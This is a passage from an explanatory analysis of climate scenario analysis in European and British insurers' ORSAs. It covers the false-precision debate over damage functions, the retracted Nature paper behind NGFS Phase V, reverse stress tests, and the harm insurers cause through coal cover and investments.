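The regulator had found that some firms took scenarios from outside suppliers without adapting them, and that others applied the results badly and wrongly concluded that their climate risk was immaterial. In its draft, it therefore expected boards to understand the limits of the models. It also expected insurers to set out in the ORSA which investments and policies they would change, and which signals they would use to decide when.

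The final changes were mostly clarifications, with more flexibility in some cases, according to KPMG (2025). HFW's *PRA publishes its final updated supervisory statement on managing climate-related risks* notes that the policy is not prescriptive and firms apply it in proportion to their exposure. Firms had six months before supervisors would ask for an analysis of their shortcomings and a plan to correct them, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Enhancing banks’ and insurers’ approaches to managing climate-related risks* (2025). That period ended in June 2026, so it is too early to say whether British ORSAs have improved.

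The British approach addresses severity directly, while the EU approach ensures that every insurer considers both a high-warming and a low-warming scenario. A British insurer has more freedom to choose a scenario that suits it, provided it can argue that the scenario is severe enough. Whether that argument succeeds depends on how closely its supervisor examines it.

### Can an insurer comply and learn nothing?

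Suppose two insurers are identical to the valley insurer, with assets of €1,000 million, own funds of €200 million and an SCR of €125 million. Each runs one scenario that ends at 1.8°C and one based on RCP 8.5, so both cover the two temperatures the directive requires.

The first insurer assumes that governments cut emissions gradually and that its coal bonds mature before policy tightens. It models the hot scenario to 2037, ten years after its first analysis, a period that EIOPA's draft guidance would count as long-term. The second insurer assumes that governments act suddenly in 2028 and that its assets fall by 13%, as in the French short-term scenario. It models the hot scenario to 2050. The flood figures come from the catastrophe model in EIOPA's draft guidance, and the value for 2037 is interpolated.

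| Solvency ratio, now 160% | First insurer | Second insurer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8°C scenario | 160% | 56% |
| RCP 8.5 scenario | 152% | 145% |

The 56% figure is based on the assumption that the insurer bears the whole loss on its investments and that its liabilities and SCR stay the same. A real firm would probably do better. Still, one board reads that its firm is resilient and the other that its firm could fall far below the legal requirement, almost entirely because of a choice that the directive leaves open. A supervisor could object that 2037 is too early to count as long-term, but would find it harder to object to a gradual transition, which is a respectable scenario and the one governments say they want.

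So an insurer that designs its own scenario can comply and learn very little. Prescribing the scenario in full would prevent this, but the French pilot shows that a supervisor's scenarios can also be mild, in which case no insurer's result stands out. When insurers design their own scenarios, the second insurer's ORSA at least gives the supervisor a reason to question the first.

A reverse stress test is harder for an insurer to soften, because it starts from the insurer's own failure. The valley insurer would fall below its SCR if it lost more than €75 million. Two €60 million floods in one year would cause such a loss if reinsurers had withdrawn, so the board would have to discuss how likely a withdrawal is. Neither of its temperature scenarios requires that discussion. The insurer can still dismiss the sequence as implausible, but it has to give its reasons, and the supervisor can compare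 them with those of other firms.

Supervisors could also ask every insurer to run a sudden version of its cooler scenario, using a published set of price falls, alongside the version it prefers. This would be little extra work for an insurer that has already sorted its investments by sector, and it would give supervisors one figure to compare across the market. The mutuals have already accepted published scenarios as a benchmark. Each insurer would keep its own scenario and have to explain to its board why the two results differ.

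## Whether long-term climate numbers are false precision

Two insurers with the same balance sheet can report solvency ratios of 160% and 56% after 1.8°C of warming, even if neither has made an arithmetic error. Critics of long-term climate analysis call such figures false precision because firms state them more exactly than the underlying knowledge allows.

Their argument has three steps. To calculate a useful number, an analyst has to know the structure of the problem (what causes the loss and how the causes combine) and estimate its parameters (how strong each cause is). For climate losses decades ahead, analysts can do neither. If an insurer produces a number anyway, it misleads boards and supervisors because it looks like the numbers they are used to trusting. Anyone who accepts all three steps should want insurers to leave long-term figures out of the ORSA.

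### What a useful number requires

Motor insurance shows why the first step is plausible. An insurer that expects 1,000 accidents costing €4,000 each forecasts claims of €4 million. The model multiplies two parameters, both estimated from past claims, and the insurer can check the forecast a year later.

But a useful number can be a threshold rather than a forecast. The valley insurer can lose €75 million before it breaches its capital requirement. That figure comes from today's balance sheet and requires no knowledge of the climate, yet the board can use it to ask what could cause a loss that large. The first step therefore holds for forecasts but not for thresholds.

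### Two damage functions, one temperature

The second step is strongest for losses to the whole economy. Economists estimate these with a damage function, a formula that converts warming into lost output. Few insurers look at one, but it largely determines economic growth, and so how investments perform, in the hot scenarios they download.

Trust, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios*, a report by Britain's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA) and the University of Exeter, cite economists' estimates that output would be 2.1% lower at 3°C of warming and 7.9% lower at 6°C. A simple formula fits both figures, with *T* as the warming in degrees:

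loss = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + 0.00238 × *T*²)

The NGFS adopted a very different function in 2024. It gives a loss of 30% by 2100 at 3°C, according to Carbon Tracker's *New NGFS scenarios represent progress on climate risk implications for financial institutions*. Altiorem's *Recalibrating climate risk* puts the previous NGFS estimate at 7–14%. The table applies all three to an economy that would produce €1,000 billion in 2100 without climate change.

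| Damage function | Loss at 3°C | Output in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Older economists' estimate | 2.1% | €979 billion |
| NGFS before 2024 | 7–14% | €860–930 billion |
| NGFS from 2024 | About 30% | About €700 billion |

The gap comes mainly from different assumptions about how long the damage lasts. In the older type of function, a hot year reduces that year's output and the economy then recovers. If warming also slows growth, the losses accumulate. An economy that grows by 2% a year for 75 years becomes 4.4 times as large, while one that grows by 1.5% becomes 3.1 times as large. Losing half a point of growth a year therefore leaves output 31% lower by the end. The 2024 function falls between the two, with a shock holding back output for up to ten years.

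Past data can't easily settle which is right. The world had warmed by only about 1.2°C when Trust and colleagues wrote, so any estimate for 3°C extrapolates well beyond the observed range.

If the valley insurer owned €100 million of shares whose value fell in proportion to output, its solvency ratio would fall from 160% to 158% under the first function and to 136% under the last. Only the fall to 136% would make the board want to discuss the insurer's investments.

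Estimates of flood claims are more reliable. Engineers know roughly how much damage a metre of water does to a house, and a catastrophe model doesn't need a damage function for the world economy. The flood estimates for EIOPA's fictional insurer still ranged from €12 million to €28 million, but mostly because of different assumptions about economic growth, which an analyst can identify and correct.

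Because Article 45a sets scenarios by temperature rather than emissions, an insurer also doesn't need to know exactly how much warming a given rise in carbon dioxide causes. Scientists' best estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere warms the planet by 3°C, but Trust and colleagues cite an 18% chance that the figure exceeds 4.5°C. This uncertainty still affects how soon the planet reaches the specified temperature.

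So the second step is roughly right for the effect of warming on the world economy and for abrupt climate changes, but too strong for floods in a known valley.

### The retracted *Nature* paper

The function that the NGFS adopted in 2024 came from *The economic commitment of climate change*, which Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published in *Nature* that April. They compared economic growth with temperature and rainfall in about 1,600 regions over four decades and used the relationship to project future losses.

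In November 2024, the NGFS built the new damage function into Phase V, the fifth edition of its long-term scenarios (NGFS 2024). The previous function used only average temperature, and the new one added temperature variability, annual rainfall, the number of wet days and extreme daily rainfall. Under current policies, the estimated loss of world output in 2050 rose from 5% to 15%, even though the NGFS had dropped the deliberately adverse assumptions it once used to compensate for a function it thought too mild. The NGFS warned users that the estimate has a wide confidence interval and leaves out tipping points.

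*Nature* published two critiques in August 2025. One concerned Uzbekistan, whose economic data for 1995 to 1999 contained errors. A statistical method can attribute false swings in output to the weather. Woodward and Ballard (2025) reported in *Climate Change Study Predicting Dire Economic Damage Is Retracted* that removing Uzbekistan cut the projected loss in 2100 from 62% to 23%.

The other critique concerned uncertainty. Neighbouring regions share weather and economic shocks, so 1,600 regions do not provide 1,600 independent observations. If they moved together in groups of 16, they would provide only as much information as 100 independent regions, and the margin of error would be four times as wide.

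The authors corrected their data and changed their method. Altiorem gives the revised mid-century loss as 17%, with a range of 6–31%. *Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025, according to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025). They planned to submit a new version. In a statement to Retraction Watch (2025), they broadly agreed with the critics. In the fuller text that PIK (2025) sent, they maintained that climate change has substantial economic effects, which outweigh the cost of ambitious climate policy.

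Christof Schötz, a PIK colleague and one of the critics, said the paper could not "serve as a basis for reliable future projections", as quoted in Washington Free Beacon's *Apocalypse Not*. Pielke (2025), in *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism*, called the retraction long overdue. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* argues that a dispute over the true figure does not negate the threat. These positions are compatible, because the direction of the effect never depended on one paper. But an insurer that used the 15% in its balance sheet needed a reliable estimate of the size as well.

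In August, NGFS (2024) added a notice to the Phase V page stating that the authors' revision had "limited impacts on results". This was too reassuring, because the authors had changed the method along with the data, so similar results were little evidence that the original method was robust. On the day of the retraction, NGFS (2025) told users to take it into account when applying Phase V, and announced an independent scientific advisory committee and an updated method for the next edition.

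The retraction affects only the outputs that include the paper's damage estimates. NGFS (2025) lists these outputs, which are mainly the physical and combined physical-and-transition results. The retraction does not affect outputs for transition risk alone, estimates of damage from individual extreme events, the separate short-term scenarios or any earlier edition. An insurer that ran Phase V for both of its temperature scenarios could keep its analysis of transition risk alone but had to reconsider the economic results of its hot scenario.

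Supervisors' own stress tests had largely not used the NGFS Phase V scenarios. Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios* lists six authorities that had used NGFS scenarios in stress tests, including the Bank of England and the European Central Bank, and all had used Phases II to IV.

The case is good evidence for the second step of the argument, since five years of data from one country moved a global estimate by 39 percentage points. It also shows that an insurer can't protect itself by choosing a respected source. The paper had passed peer review, and a risk manager who downloads a growth path has no practical way to check Uzbek statistics from the 1990s.

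### Do the numbers mislead anyone?

Trust and colleagues examined climate results published by major British investors. One investor reported that its returns would be 0.2% a year lower in both an orderly and a disorderly transition, but only 0.1% a year lower in a "hot-house world" with at least 3°C of warming. Over 40 years, losing 0.1% a year reduces a portfolio by about 4%. It is hard to believe that the hottest future would reduce returns the least, and even harder to believe that anyone can measure the difference to a tenth of a percent.

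All of these investors, however, stated that their hot-house results probably understated physical risk. Three other institutions declined to publish numbers because of their models' limitations, and one gave ranges. The ranges did not help much, because they too showed a smaller loss in the hot-house world (2–3.5%) than in a disorderly transition (more than 5%).

The best evidence of actual harm is the British regulator's finding that some firms had wrongly judged their climate risk immaterial. There is also some evidence that boards ignore the numbers. Julius Pursaill, an investment adviser to the pension provider Cushon, wrote in a comment printed with the 2023 report that scenario analysis had led few pension trustees to change their investments much.

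Before EIOPA's opinion, many insurers wrote only general sentences about climate change, without numbers, and a board can learn as little from those as from a misleading figure. So the danger in the third step is real, but it doesn't follow that insurers should stop calculating.

### Critics who think the risk is invented

The economist John Cochrane told senators in March 2021 that climate change "poses no measurable risk to the financial system" (*Testimony of John H. Cochrane to US Senate Committee on Banking*). At the same hearing, Zycher called attempts by financial institutions to predict climate effects "politicized and futile" (*Climate "Risk" and the Distortion of U.S. Financial Markets*, 2021).

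Cochrane's essay *Climate risk to the financial system* (July 2021) argues from definitions. Climate is the probability distribution of the weather, risk means the unexpected, and systemic risk means a collapse of the whole financial system. A climate risk to the system would therefore be a sudden, unexpected change in the weather's distribution, large enough to wipe out banks' capital and start a run on their short-term debt. Cochrane adds that "loans for 2100 have not been made yet," that regulators can look ahead five or at most ten years, and that no climate science predicts such an event in that time.

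He applied the same reasoning to the transition. Everyone knows that coal and oil companies will decline, he argued, so their investors will lose more only if the decline is faster than expected. He added that past financial crises came from fashionable industries, not from declining ones such as typewriter manufacturing. He concluded that regulators were using financial rules to pursue climate policies that legislatures would not pass.

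Much of Cochrane's argument does not apply to the ORSA. He was writing about the whole financial system, but an ORSA concerns one insurer, whose policyholders can suffer even if the system is fine. Insurers also fund themselves mainly with premiums, not short-term debt. And life insurers already owe annuity payments decades ahead, while banks have not yet made the loans they will hold in 2100.

His point about expectations is stronger. If coal bond prices already reflect a gradual transition, a smooth scenario will show little loss, as it did in the French exercises. His suspicion about motives has some basis, because the NGFS states that it wants to mobilise finance for a sustainable economy, but a supervisor's motives don't affect the risk of flooding.

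Schmedders and van der Ploeg (2021) replied directly to Cochrane, calling his position "a counsel of despair" and arguing that the 2008 crisis had shown that regulation matters even when it is hard to optimise.

### Critics who think the numbers are too low

Trust and colleagues object to the same models for the opposite reason. Most damage functions leave out tipping points, thresholds beyond which a change becomes irreversible, such as the loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet or the Amazon rainforest. One such change can set off another. The functions also leave out mass migration and much of the damage from rising seas. About two billion people depend on meltwater from the Himalayas, and hundreds of millions of them live on low-lying land that the sea may flood by 2050. A smooth curve drawn through past temperatures can't represent the loss of meltwater and the flooding happening together.

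Trust and colleagues compared three credible institutions' estimates of world output in 2100 in a hot-house world. One projected a loss of 73%, another a loss of 18%, and the third projected continued growth. Trust and colleagues also warned that firms could "hide behind" the NGFS scenarios without understanding them. The NGFS and the Financial Stability Board had cautioned in November 2022 that exercises based on these scenarios might understate the risks.

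Two more joint reports followed. *Climate Scorpion* (2024) also concerned extreme outcomes, as the Government Actuary's Department describes in *Climate scientists and actuaries show the sting in climate's tail*. *Planetary Solvency* (2025) warned that without rapid action the world could lose half its output between 2070 and 2090. The actuaries' own objection applies to that figure, because nobody has a tested model of an economy under such stress. It makes more sense as a description of a disaster to avoid than as an estimate.

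The retraction weakened the case for one high number but did not resolve this criticism. Both the retracted function and the one before it omitted tipping points. Carbon Tracker thought even Phase V understated the danger because it assumed strong economic growth throughout.

The two groups of critics agree about the limits of risk measurement. Cochrane wrote that it cannot protect anyone against "un-modeled 'tipping points'", and he recommended much more equity capital, which absorbs losses from any cause. More capital would help if the danger were a sudden shock, but it would not help the valley insurer's board decide whether to lend to a coastal hotel.

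### Acting without a reliable number

In a 2021 paper in *Ecological Economics*, Hugues Chenet, Josh Ryan-Collins and Frank van Lerven argue that climate change involves radical uncertainty, meaning that nobody can list all the outcomes or attach reliable probabilities to them. They say better disclosure and models won't remove this uncertainty in time. Because the harm could be catastrophic and irreversible, they want financial authorities to take precautions now, including steering finance away from activities that clearly harm the climate.

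A precautionary approach avoids waiting for a perfect measurement while the danger grows. EIOPA took nearly the opposite approach in 2019, when it wanted proof of a difference in risk before recommending different capital charges. But a supervisor taking precautions still has to judge how much capital or which investments are prudent, and insurers that withdraw from risky areas as a precaution leave households without cover. Precaution is easiest to defend where it costs little. For example, an insurer can avoid buying a 30-year bond from a coal company when similar bonds from other companies pay almost as much.

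Holding extra capital has moved closer to practice. In *Central banks could use capital buffers to protect against climate risks*, De Meulemeester (2026) reports that the NGFS's updated guide for supervisors, published in September 2026, proposes a range of tools for climate and nature-related risks.

### Asking for less precision

EIOPA had anticipated part of the objection in its 2021 opinion, when it asked for less precision in long-term scenarios. It reasoned that short-term figures have to be accurate because they determine whether an insurer complies with its capital requirement, while a "what if" analysis can concentrate on the main causes of loss. EIOPA also noted that even if governments' policies and technological change were known in advance, their effects on physical and transition risk would remain uncertain.

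The opinion does not define lower precision, but rounding is not enough. If different damage functions give the valley insurer a ratio anywhere from 136% to 158%, reporting "about 160%" is still misleading. It would be more honest to give both ends of the range and name the assumption that accounts for the difference.

A rough number can also rank exposures. EIOPA's simple method gave average yearly flood losses at 3°C of 13 on a Finnish portfolio and 34 on a Swedish one. If the true losses were twice as high in both countries, the Swedish portfolio's would still be larger. Trust and colleagues accept this use of models, as long as nobody treats the results as accurate.

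A ranking of risks is unreliable when the errors differ from one risk to another. An insurer can't reliably compare floods with coal bonds if its flood model is good but its estimate of future climate policy is a guess. The British investors' results have the same problem across scenarios, because their models left out more of the damage in the hot-house world than in the others. Rankings of similar exposures within a scenario are therefore more reliable than comparisons between scenarios.

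A narrative scenario describes a sequence of events in words and adds numbers only where they help. For example, two floods lead reinsurers to withdraw from a valley, banks stop lending on houses there, and customers move away. The board can look for the point at which it would have to act. A narrative can also include a tipping point that no model covers. But a good story may seem more likely than it is, and an insurer can write one in which everything ends well.

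### Starting from failure

A reverse stress test starts from an insurer's failure and works back to its possible causes, so it needs no damage function. The valley insurer would use up its €75 million margin if it suffered a €60 million flood loss without reinsurance and its €1,000 million of assets fell by just over 1.5%. The board can then watch for early signs that reinsurers might withdraw, such as a sharp rise in the price at renewal.

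Trust and colleagues suggest a similar approach for the whole economy. An analyst assumes that output falls to zero at some temperature and works backwards. If that temperature is 6°C and losses grow with the square of warming, the loss at 3°C is 25%. If it is 5°C, the loss is 36%. If it is 6°C but losses grow with the cube of warming, the loss is 12.5%. These figures rest on guesses, so they are no more precise than the ones they replace. But all are far above 2.1%, so a board that believes in any such limit can't accept the mildest estimate.

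Reverse stress tests don't show how likely a failure is, and they suit sudden losses better than a slow decline, in which customers leave over 20 years and no single event breaks the firm. An insurer can partly correct for this by defining failure as the point at which its business is no longer viable. According to Spencer, the British regulator used a similar definition in its 2025 draft when it asked what climate scenario would prevent a firm from carrying out its business.

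The replies do not answer all the critics equally well.

| Reply | Cochrane: no measurable risk | Trust and colleagues: numbers too low | Chenet and colleagues: no reliable probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | No | No, a rounded number can still be too low | Partly |
| Ranking exposures | Partly, for near-term losses | Yes, if the omissions affect the exposures equally | Partly |
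| Ranges | No | Only if they include what the models omit | Only if they imply no probabilities |
| Narrative scenarios | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reverse stress tests | Mostly | Yes | Yes |

Reverse stress tests come closest to satisfying everyone. They address Cochrane's complaint that regulators concentrate on climate and neglect wars, pandemics and cyberattacks, because an insurer that assumes its own failure and works back to the causes can arrive at any of these. They can't answer his charge that supervisors have a political motive, nor could any other analytical method.

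### The choice facing insurers in late 2026

The science behind long-term estimates of climate damage remains unsettled. *Assessing socioeconomic risks of climate change through integrated modelling*, a review published in January 2026 by Chang, Mi and colleagues, still lists uncertainty, the conversion of damage into money, long-term economic effects and adaptation to extreme weather among the main unsolved problems. The Grantham Research Institute at the London School of Economics describes existing estimates as "fragmented, incomplete and deeply uncertain" in its summary of *Comprehensive national climate damage assessments framework applied to the UK*.

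The NGFS made its scenarios one of three priorities in its July 2026 strategy. It had promised a new edition with a different method by the end of the year, and PIK's *NGFS VI* describes the scientists' work on it. In late October, the new scenarios were not yet on the NGFS's publications list.

Insurers preparing their first analysis under Article 45a therefore face a difficult choice between editions of the NGFS scenarios. Phase V contains damage estimates from a retracted *Nature* paper, and Phase IV relies on a function that the NGFS itself thought likely to underestimate losses. Any flaws in the next edition may also take time to emerge, since critiques of the *Nature* paper took 16 months to appear.

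An insurer could run its hot scenario twice, once with world output in 2050 falling by 5% and once with it falling by 15%, and compare the decisions that follow instead of the solvency ratios. If the valley insurer would shorten the maturity of its bonds in both cases, the disputed number doesn't affect that decision. If it would do so only at 15%, the board knows that its decision depends on a figure nobody can yet verify, and can ask what it would cost to act anyway.

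## Risks to the firm and harms caused by the firm

Whichever damage estimate an insurer uses, its climate scenarios measure only its own losses. These losses come from inward risk, the harm that outside events may cause the insurer, such as a flood that leads to claims. The scenarios leave out outward risk, the harm the insurer may cause through the activities it insures and invests in, for example by covering a coal mine that could not operate without insurance.

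The ORSA deals mainly with risks to the insurer. Article 45a requires an analysis of each scenario's "impact on the business of the undertaking", and under EIOPA's test a risk is material only if it could influence the insurer's own board and staff. The plans with targets under Article 44(2b) also concern the insurer's own financial risks. An insurer can therefore run both scenarios properly without estimating the harm to anyone else.

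### A coal mine with low climate risk

Suppose the valley insurer also covers a coal mine's buildings and machinery. It earns about €0.5 million a year from the policy and would pay at most €8 million if the mine burnt down. Burning the mine's coal in power stations releases 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If each tonne does €100 of damage, the yearly damage is €1 billion.

In the cooler scenario, the mine closes and the insurer loses €0.5 million a year in profit. In the hotter scenario, the mine stays open and the profit continues. Both results are far below the €10 million that an insurer with own funds of €200 million might treat as material. The insurer also bears almost none of the €1 billion. If it paid for one part in 100,000 of the world's climate damage, its share would be €10,000 a year, a fiftieth of its profit on the policy.

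The result is low because the insurer renews the policy every year, so it can leave as soon as the business turns bad, and because the mine is a small part of its business. EIOPA warns that a shift to a greener economy would threaten insurers that rely on customers in carbon-intensive sectors, so an insurer that specialises in mines should find a high transition risk.

The full €1 billion overstates the valley insurer's contribution. The mining company digs the coal, the power stations burn it, and another insurer might take over the policy if the valley insurer withdrew. The valley insurer's contribution may be close to zero if the mine can easily find cover elsewhere, and much larger if no other firm is willing to insure it. Harm to others is therefore harder to attribute to one insurer than a flood claim is.

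### How harm comes back to the insurer

Some of the harm does return to the insurer, and EIOPA includes this in transition risk. The main channels are policy, reputation and lawsuits.

Government policy is the most direct risk to the insurer. If a government taxes coal heavily or closes a mine the insurer covers, the insurer loses a customer. If it also owned the mining company's bonds, it would probably lose more, because it can't cancel a bond after 12 months as it can an insurance contract.

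An insurer with a reputation for damaging the climate may struggle to attract customers, employees, business partners and investors. But the loss has to be large to outweigh the profit from the damaging business. If the valley insurer collects €300 million a year in premiums and keeps 5% as profit, it would have to lose customers who pay €10 million a year, or about 3% of its business, to cancel out the €0.5 million it earns from the mine. Customers would also have to know about the mine, and the ORSA is confidential.

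Lawsuits can affect an insurer directly or through its customers. In its 2019 opinion, EIOPA followed the Bank of England in treating liability as a separate climate risk. It said a claim would likely allege that a company had failed to reduce its harm to the climate, adapt, or disclose its risks. EIOPA acknowledged that the effect on liability insurance could be large but did not analyse it in the time available.

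Policy limits cap how much of the harm returns to the insurer as losses in this way. Suppose the valley insurer also sells the mining company liability cover of up to €20 million, and a court orders the company to pay €500 million to people its coal has harmed. The insurer pays €20 million, which its ORSA would correctly record as a loss, and its solvency ratio falls from 160% to 144%. If the mining company has only €100 million of its own, the victims never receive the remaining €380 million.

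### When the harm exceeds the firm's means

The mining company's position is an example of what economists call the judgment-proof problem. A firm that can't pay for all the damage it might do has too little reason to prevent it.

A firm with own funds of €1 billion might have a 1% chance of causing €100 billion of harm. The expected harm is then €1 billion (1% of €100 billion). But the owners of a limited company can lose no more than they have in it, so the firm's own expected loss is at most €10 million (1% of €1 billion), one hundredth of the expected harm.

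Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, works out the consequences in a simple model. Let *x* be the cost of the firm's precautions, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident given those precautions, *L* the harm and *y* the firm's assets. Society is best off when *x* + *p*(*x*) × *L* is as small as possible. A risk-neutral firm that must pay for any accident it causes but has assets worth less than *L* will minimise *x* + *p*(*x*) × *y* instead. A firm with assets below €1 billion will therefore take the same precautions whether the harm would be €1 billion or €100 billion.

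Suppose a safety measure would halve the probability of the accident to 0.5%.

| € million | Expected harm to everyone | Expected loss to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Without the measure | 1,000 | 10 |
| With the measure | 500 | 5 |
| Most that the measure is worth | 500 | 5 |

If the measure costs €50 million, adopting it would give society a net gain of €450 million but lose the firm €45 million. The firm also has too strong an incentive to engage in the activity at all. If the activity brings in €200 million, the firm will go ahead even though the expected harm is five times as large. Shavell's own example is an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

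The legal rule makes some difference to the firm's decision. Under strict liability, which the calculation above assumes, the firm pays for every accident it causes. Under a negligence rule it pays only if it took too little care, so adequate precautions remove its liability. If the same measure cost €8 million and a court would regard it as adequate care, the firm would adopt it under the negligence rule to avoid an expected liability of €10 million. Under strict liability it would not, because the measure would reduce its expected liability by only €5 million. If the measure cost €50 million, the firm would refuse it under either rule.

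These figures somewhat exaggerate the firm's indifference. If it fails, its owners also lose future profits, which can be worth more than its own funds, and its managers may lose their jobs. If the firm were worth €3 billion to its owners, their expected loss would be €30 million, still only 3% of the expected harm.

If the firm were an insurer, solvency rules would address part of the problem. The Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR) has to cover losses with a probability of more than 0.5% in a year, so a 1% yearly chance of owing €100 billion would put the insurer in breach. But if the same 1% is spread over 20 years, the yearly probability is about 0.05%, and the SCR would not have to cover the loss. A reverse stress test would reveal the danger, but it would not distinguish a €2 billion disaster from a €100 billion one, because either would ruin the insurer.

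Each remedy that Shavell considers has a drawback. A law could require firms to buy liability insurance. In the example, a fair premium would be €1 billion, and the firm would abandon an activity that brings in only €200 million. But this works only if an insurer can pay €100 billion and check the firm's precautions. If the insurer can't check them, the firm may take even less care than before, because it no longer risks its own money.

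A law could also require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that this can keep out firms with few assets that should be allowed to operate. The 1986 paper gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars of damage but has an expected damage of only about $100,000. A firm able to pay $100,000 should be allowed to run the plant, but a $2 million asset requirement would exclude many such firms. Direct safety regulation avoids this problem, but it depends on the regulator knowing what precautions to require. It also leaves firms too willing to engage in the activity, because they don't pay for the harm that remains when they follow the rules.

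An insurer is rarely in the position of the firm in the example, because it usually contributes to harm through its customers. The gap between the risks a firm faces and the harms it causes is likely to matter more for firms that could cause a catastrophe themselves, and critics also raise this concern about developers of frontier AI. For the coal mine, the gap also exists because most of the people harmed by its emissions can't successfully sue anyone, so even a very rich insurer would not expect to pay them.

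### Double materiality and its smaller reach

Some EU rules do require insurers to consider the effects of their own activities. The broadest is double materiality in corporate sustainability reporting, which requires a company to report on a topic if it affects the company's finances or if the company's activities significantly affect people or the environment. The coal mine could therefore make climate change material in an insurer's sustainability report but not in its ORSA.

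The EU has kept this principle but now applies it to far fewer companies. In 2025 a "stop-the-clock" directive postponed some reporting duties, according to A&O Shearman's *Omnibus I Directive Published In OJ*. *Directive (EU) 2026/470* then reduced the scope in February 2026. The law firm Eubelius describes the earlier threshold for large companies.

| | Before | Since the 2026 directive |
|---|---|---|
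| Balance sheet | €25 million | No test |
| Yearly turnover | €50 million | More than €450 million |
| Employees | 250 | More than 1,000 |
| Tests to meet | Two of the three | Both |

The new limits apply to insurers too. The valley insurer, with assets of €1 billion and premiums of €300 million, was above the old threshold but is below the new one. An insurer with premiums of €2 billion and 900 employees is also exempt. Lawmakers reasoned that the largest companies have the greatest effects on people and the environment and can best afford the cost. That is plausible for manufacturers but less so for insurers, because a specialist firm or a reinsurer with 200 employees can cover many mines.

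The European Commission adopted shorter sustainability reporting standards on 3 July 2026. According to EY's *European Commission adopts revised ESRS for sustainability reporting*, they retain double materiality but have fewer mandatory data points and more exemptions. The law firm Arendt warns in *Revised European Sustainability Reporting Standards* that the materiality assessment still largely determines what a company reports, and that the Commission strengthened it in several respects. The cut in data points may therefore save the remaining companies less work than it appears to. They must use the new standards from the 2027 financial year and may use them for 2026. According to EFRAG's *European Commission Publishes Delegated Act on Revised ESRS*, the Parliament and the Council received the standards for scrutiny and could still reject them.

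Reporting companies also face limits on what they can demand for their sustainability reports from business partners with up to 1,000 employees. If the mine is that small, it can refuse to give an insurer more information than a voluntary standard contains. The limit doesn't apply to information the insurer needs for its own risk management. So an insurer may be able to ask about the mine's flood defences for the ORSA but not obtain equally detailed information about the mine's effect on a nearby river for the public report.

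The simplification doesn't change the ORSA directly. But in the 2026 directive's recitals, the European Union asks whether sustainability rules for the financial sector need to change to stay consistent with the reduced reporting duties. Insurers that want lighter climate rules in Solvency II could cite those recitals.

### The effects of investments

Solvency II contains a narrower duty to consider effects outside the firm. Under its prudent person principle, insurers may invest only in assets whose risks they can properly identify and manage. Article 275a of the delegated regulation, which EIOPA reproduces in its *Integration of sustainability risks in the prudent person principle*, adds that insurers must "take into account" how their investments could affect sustainability factors in the long run, including the environment, the treatment of employees and respect for human rights. Better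 Regulation's *Article 275a Integration of sustainability risks in the prudent person principle* (2022) dates the provision from 2 August 2022. The European Parliament and Council have since added a similar duty to the directive, in Article 132(5).

"Take into account" is a weak requirement. An insurer choosing between a coal company's bond and a wind company's bond has to consider the long-term environmental effects of each company's activities, but it can still buy the coal bond. The article sets no method for measuring these effects and no limit on them.

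Lawmakers also limited the duty to investments, where insurers can usually find a close substitute for a harmful asset. Article 275a would not require an insurer that sold all its coal bonds to consider the effects of continuing to insure coal mines. In 2019 EIOPA had called it "prudentially relevant" to require insurers to consider the effects of both their investments and their underwriting.

### Activities that could become a systemic risk

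Only one part of the amended ORSA rules clearly covers harms caused by the insurer. Under Article 45(1)(e)(ii), a supervisor can ask an insurer to analyse any of its activities that may affect the economy and financial markets and could become a source of systemic risk, meaning a danger to the whole financial system. The American insurer AIG is the standard example. It sold banks protection against losses on debt securities, and in 2008 the US government rescued it to prevent its failure from spreading.

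Suppose a life insurer holds €2 billion of one coal company's bonds. In its usual ORSA, the insurer would assess how a fall in the bonds' price would affect it. Under Article 45(1)(e)(ii), the supervisor could also ask how the market and other holders would be affected if the insurer sold all the bonds in a week.

The supervisor must give reasons for its request. Small and non-complex insurers are exempt, as are firms that their supervisor has allowed to use the same relief. In November 2025, EIOPA proposed combining a threshold of €20 billion in assets with risk-based criteria, so a firm like the valley insurer would normally not receive a request. Supervisors then study the analyses together and tell insurers what to consider in future assessments.

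Insurance Europe told EIOPA that factors such as interest rates and credit cycles can pose material risks to insurers and belong in the ORSA where appropriate, but that the scope of the new duty should be proportionate to its benefit. These comments address the part of the new rules that covers risks to insurers, but not the part that covers risks insurers pose to others.

A literal reading of the directive would extend Article 45(1)(e)(ii) well beyond financial markets. Article 45(1a) lists climate change among the "macroeconomic and financial markets' developments" that the article covers. A supervisor could then ask an insurer how its cover for coal mines affects climate change and whether this could become a systemic risk. The second condition makes such a request hard to justify, since one insurer's policies have a tiny effect on the climate. The lawmakers' examples of systemic concerns,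 such as herd behaviour and excessive concentration in one sector, also suggest they had finance in mind.

### Should an ORSA count harm to others?

Those who want the ORSA to cover only risks to the insurer argue that Solvency II exists mainly to protect policyholders, and that a supervisor with that task has no special knowledge of how much coal a country should burn. Other laws address the harm more directly, such as the EU's carbon market, which charges power stations for their emissions. If the carbon price equalled the damage, the coal's users would already be paying for it, and counting it again in an insurer's assessment would add nothing. A confidential report to an insurance supervisor is also a poor way to protect victims, who never see it.

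EIOPA applies similar reasoning to capital. Mondaq reports that EIOPA has recommended extra capital charges for fossil fuel shares and bonds on the grounds that these assets are riskier for the insurers that hold them. The recommendation would not affect the insurance policy on the coal mine.

The opposing view is that an insurer can't assess its own risk properly if it ignores its contribution to harm. The mines, factories and companies that do the most damage are the most likely targets of new taxes and lawsuits, so a list of harmful activities gives an insurer early warning of losses. The list can also cover social risks, which EIOPA thinks should be treated similarly. It plans guidance on assessing their materiality in the ORSA. For example, an insurer that covers a factory with dangerous working conditions has good reason to find out about them before injured workers file claims.

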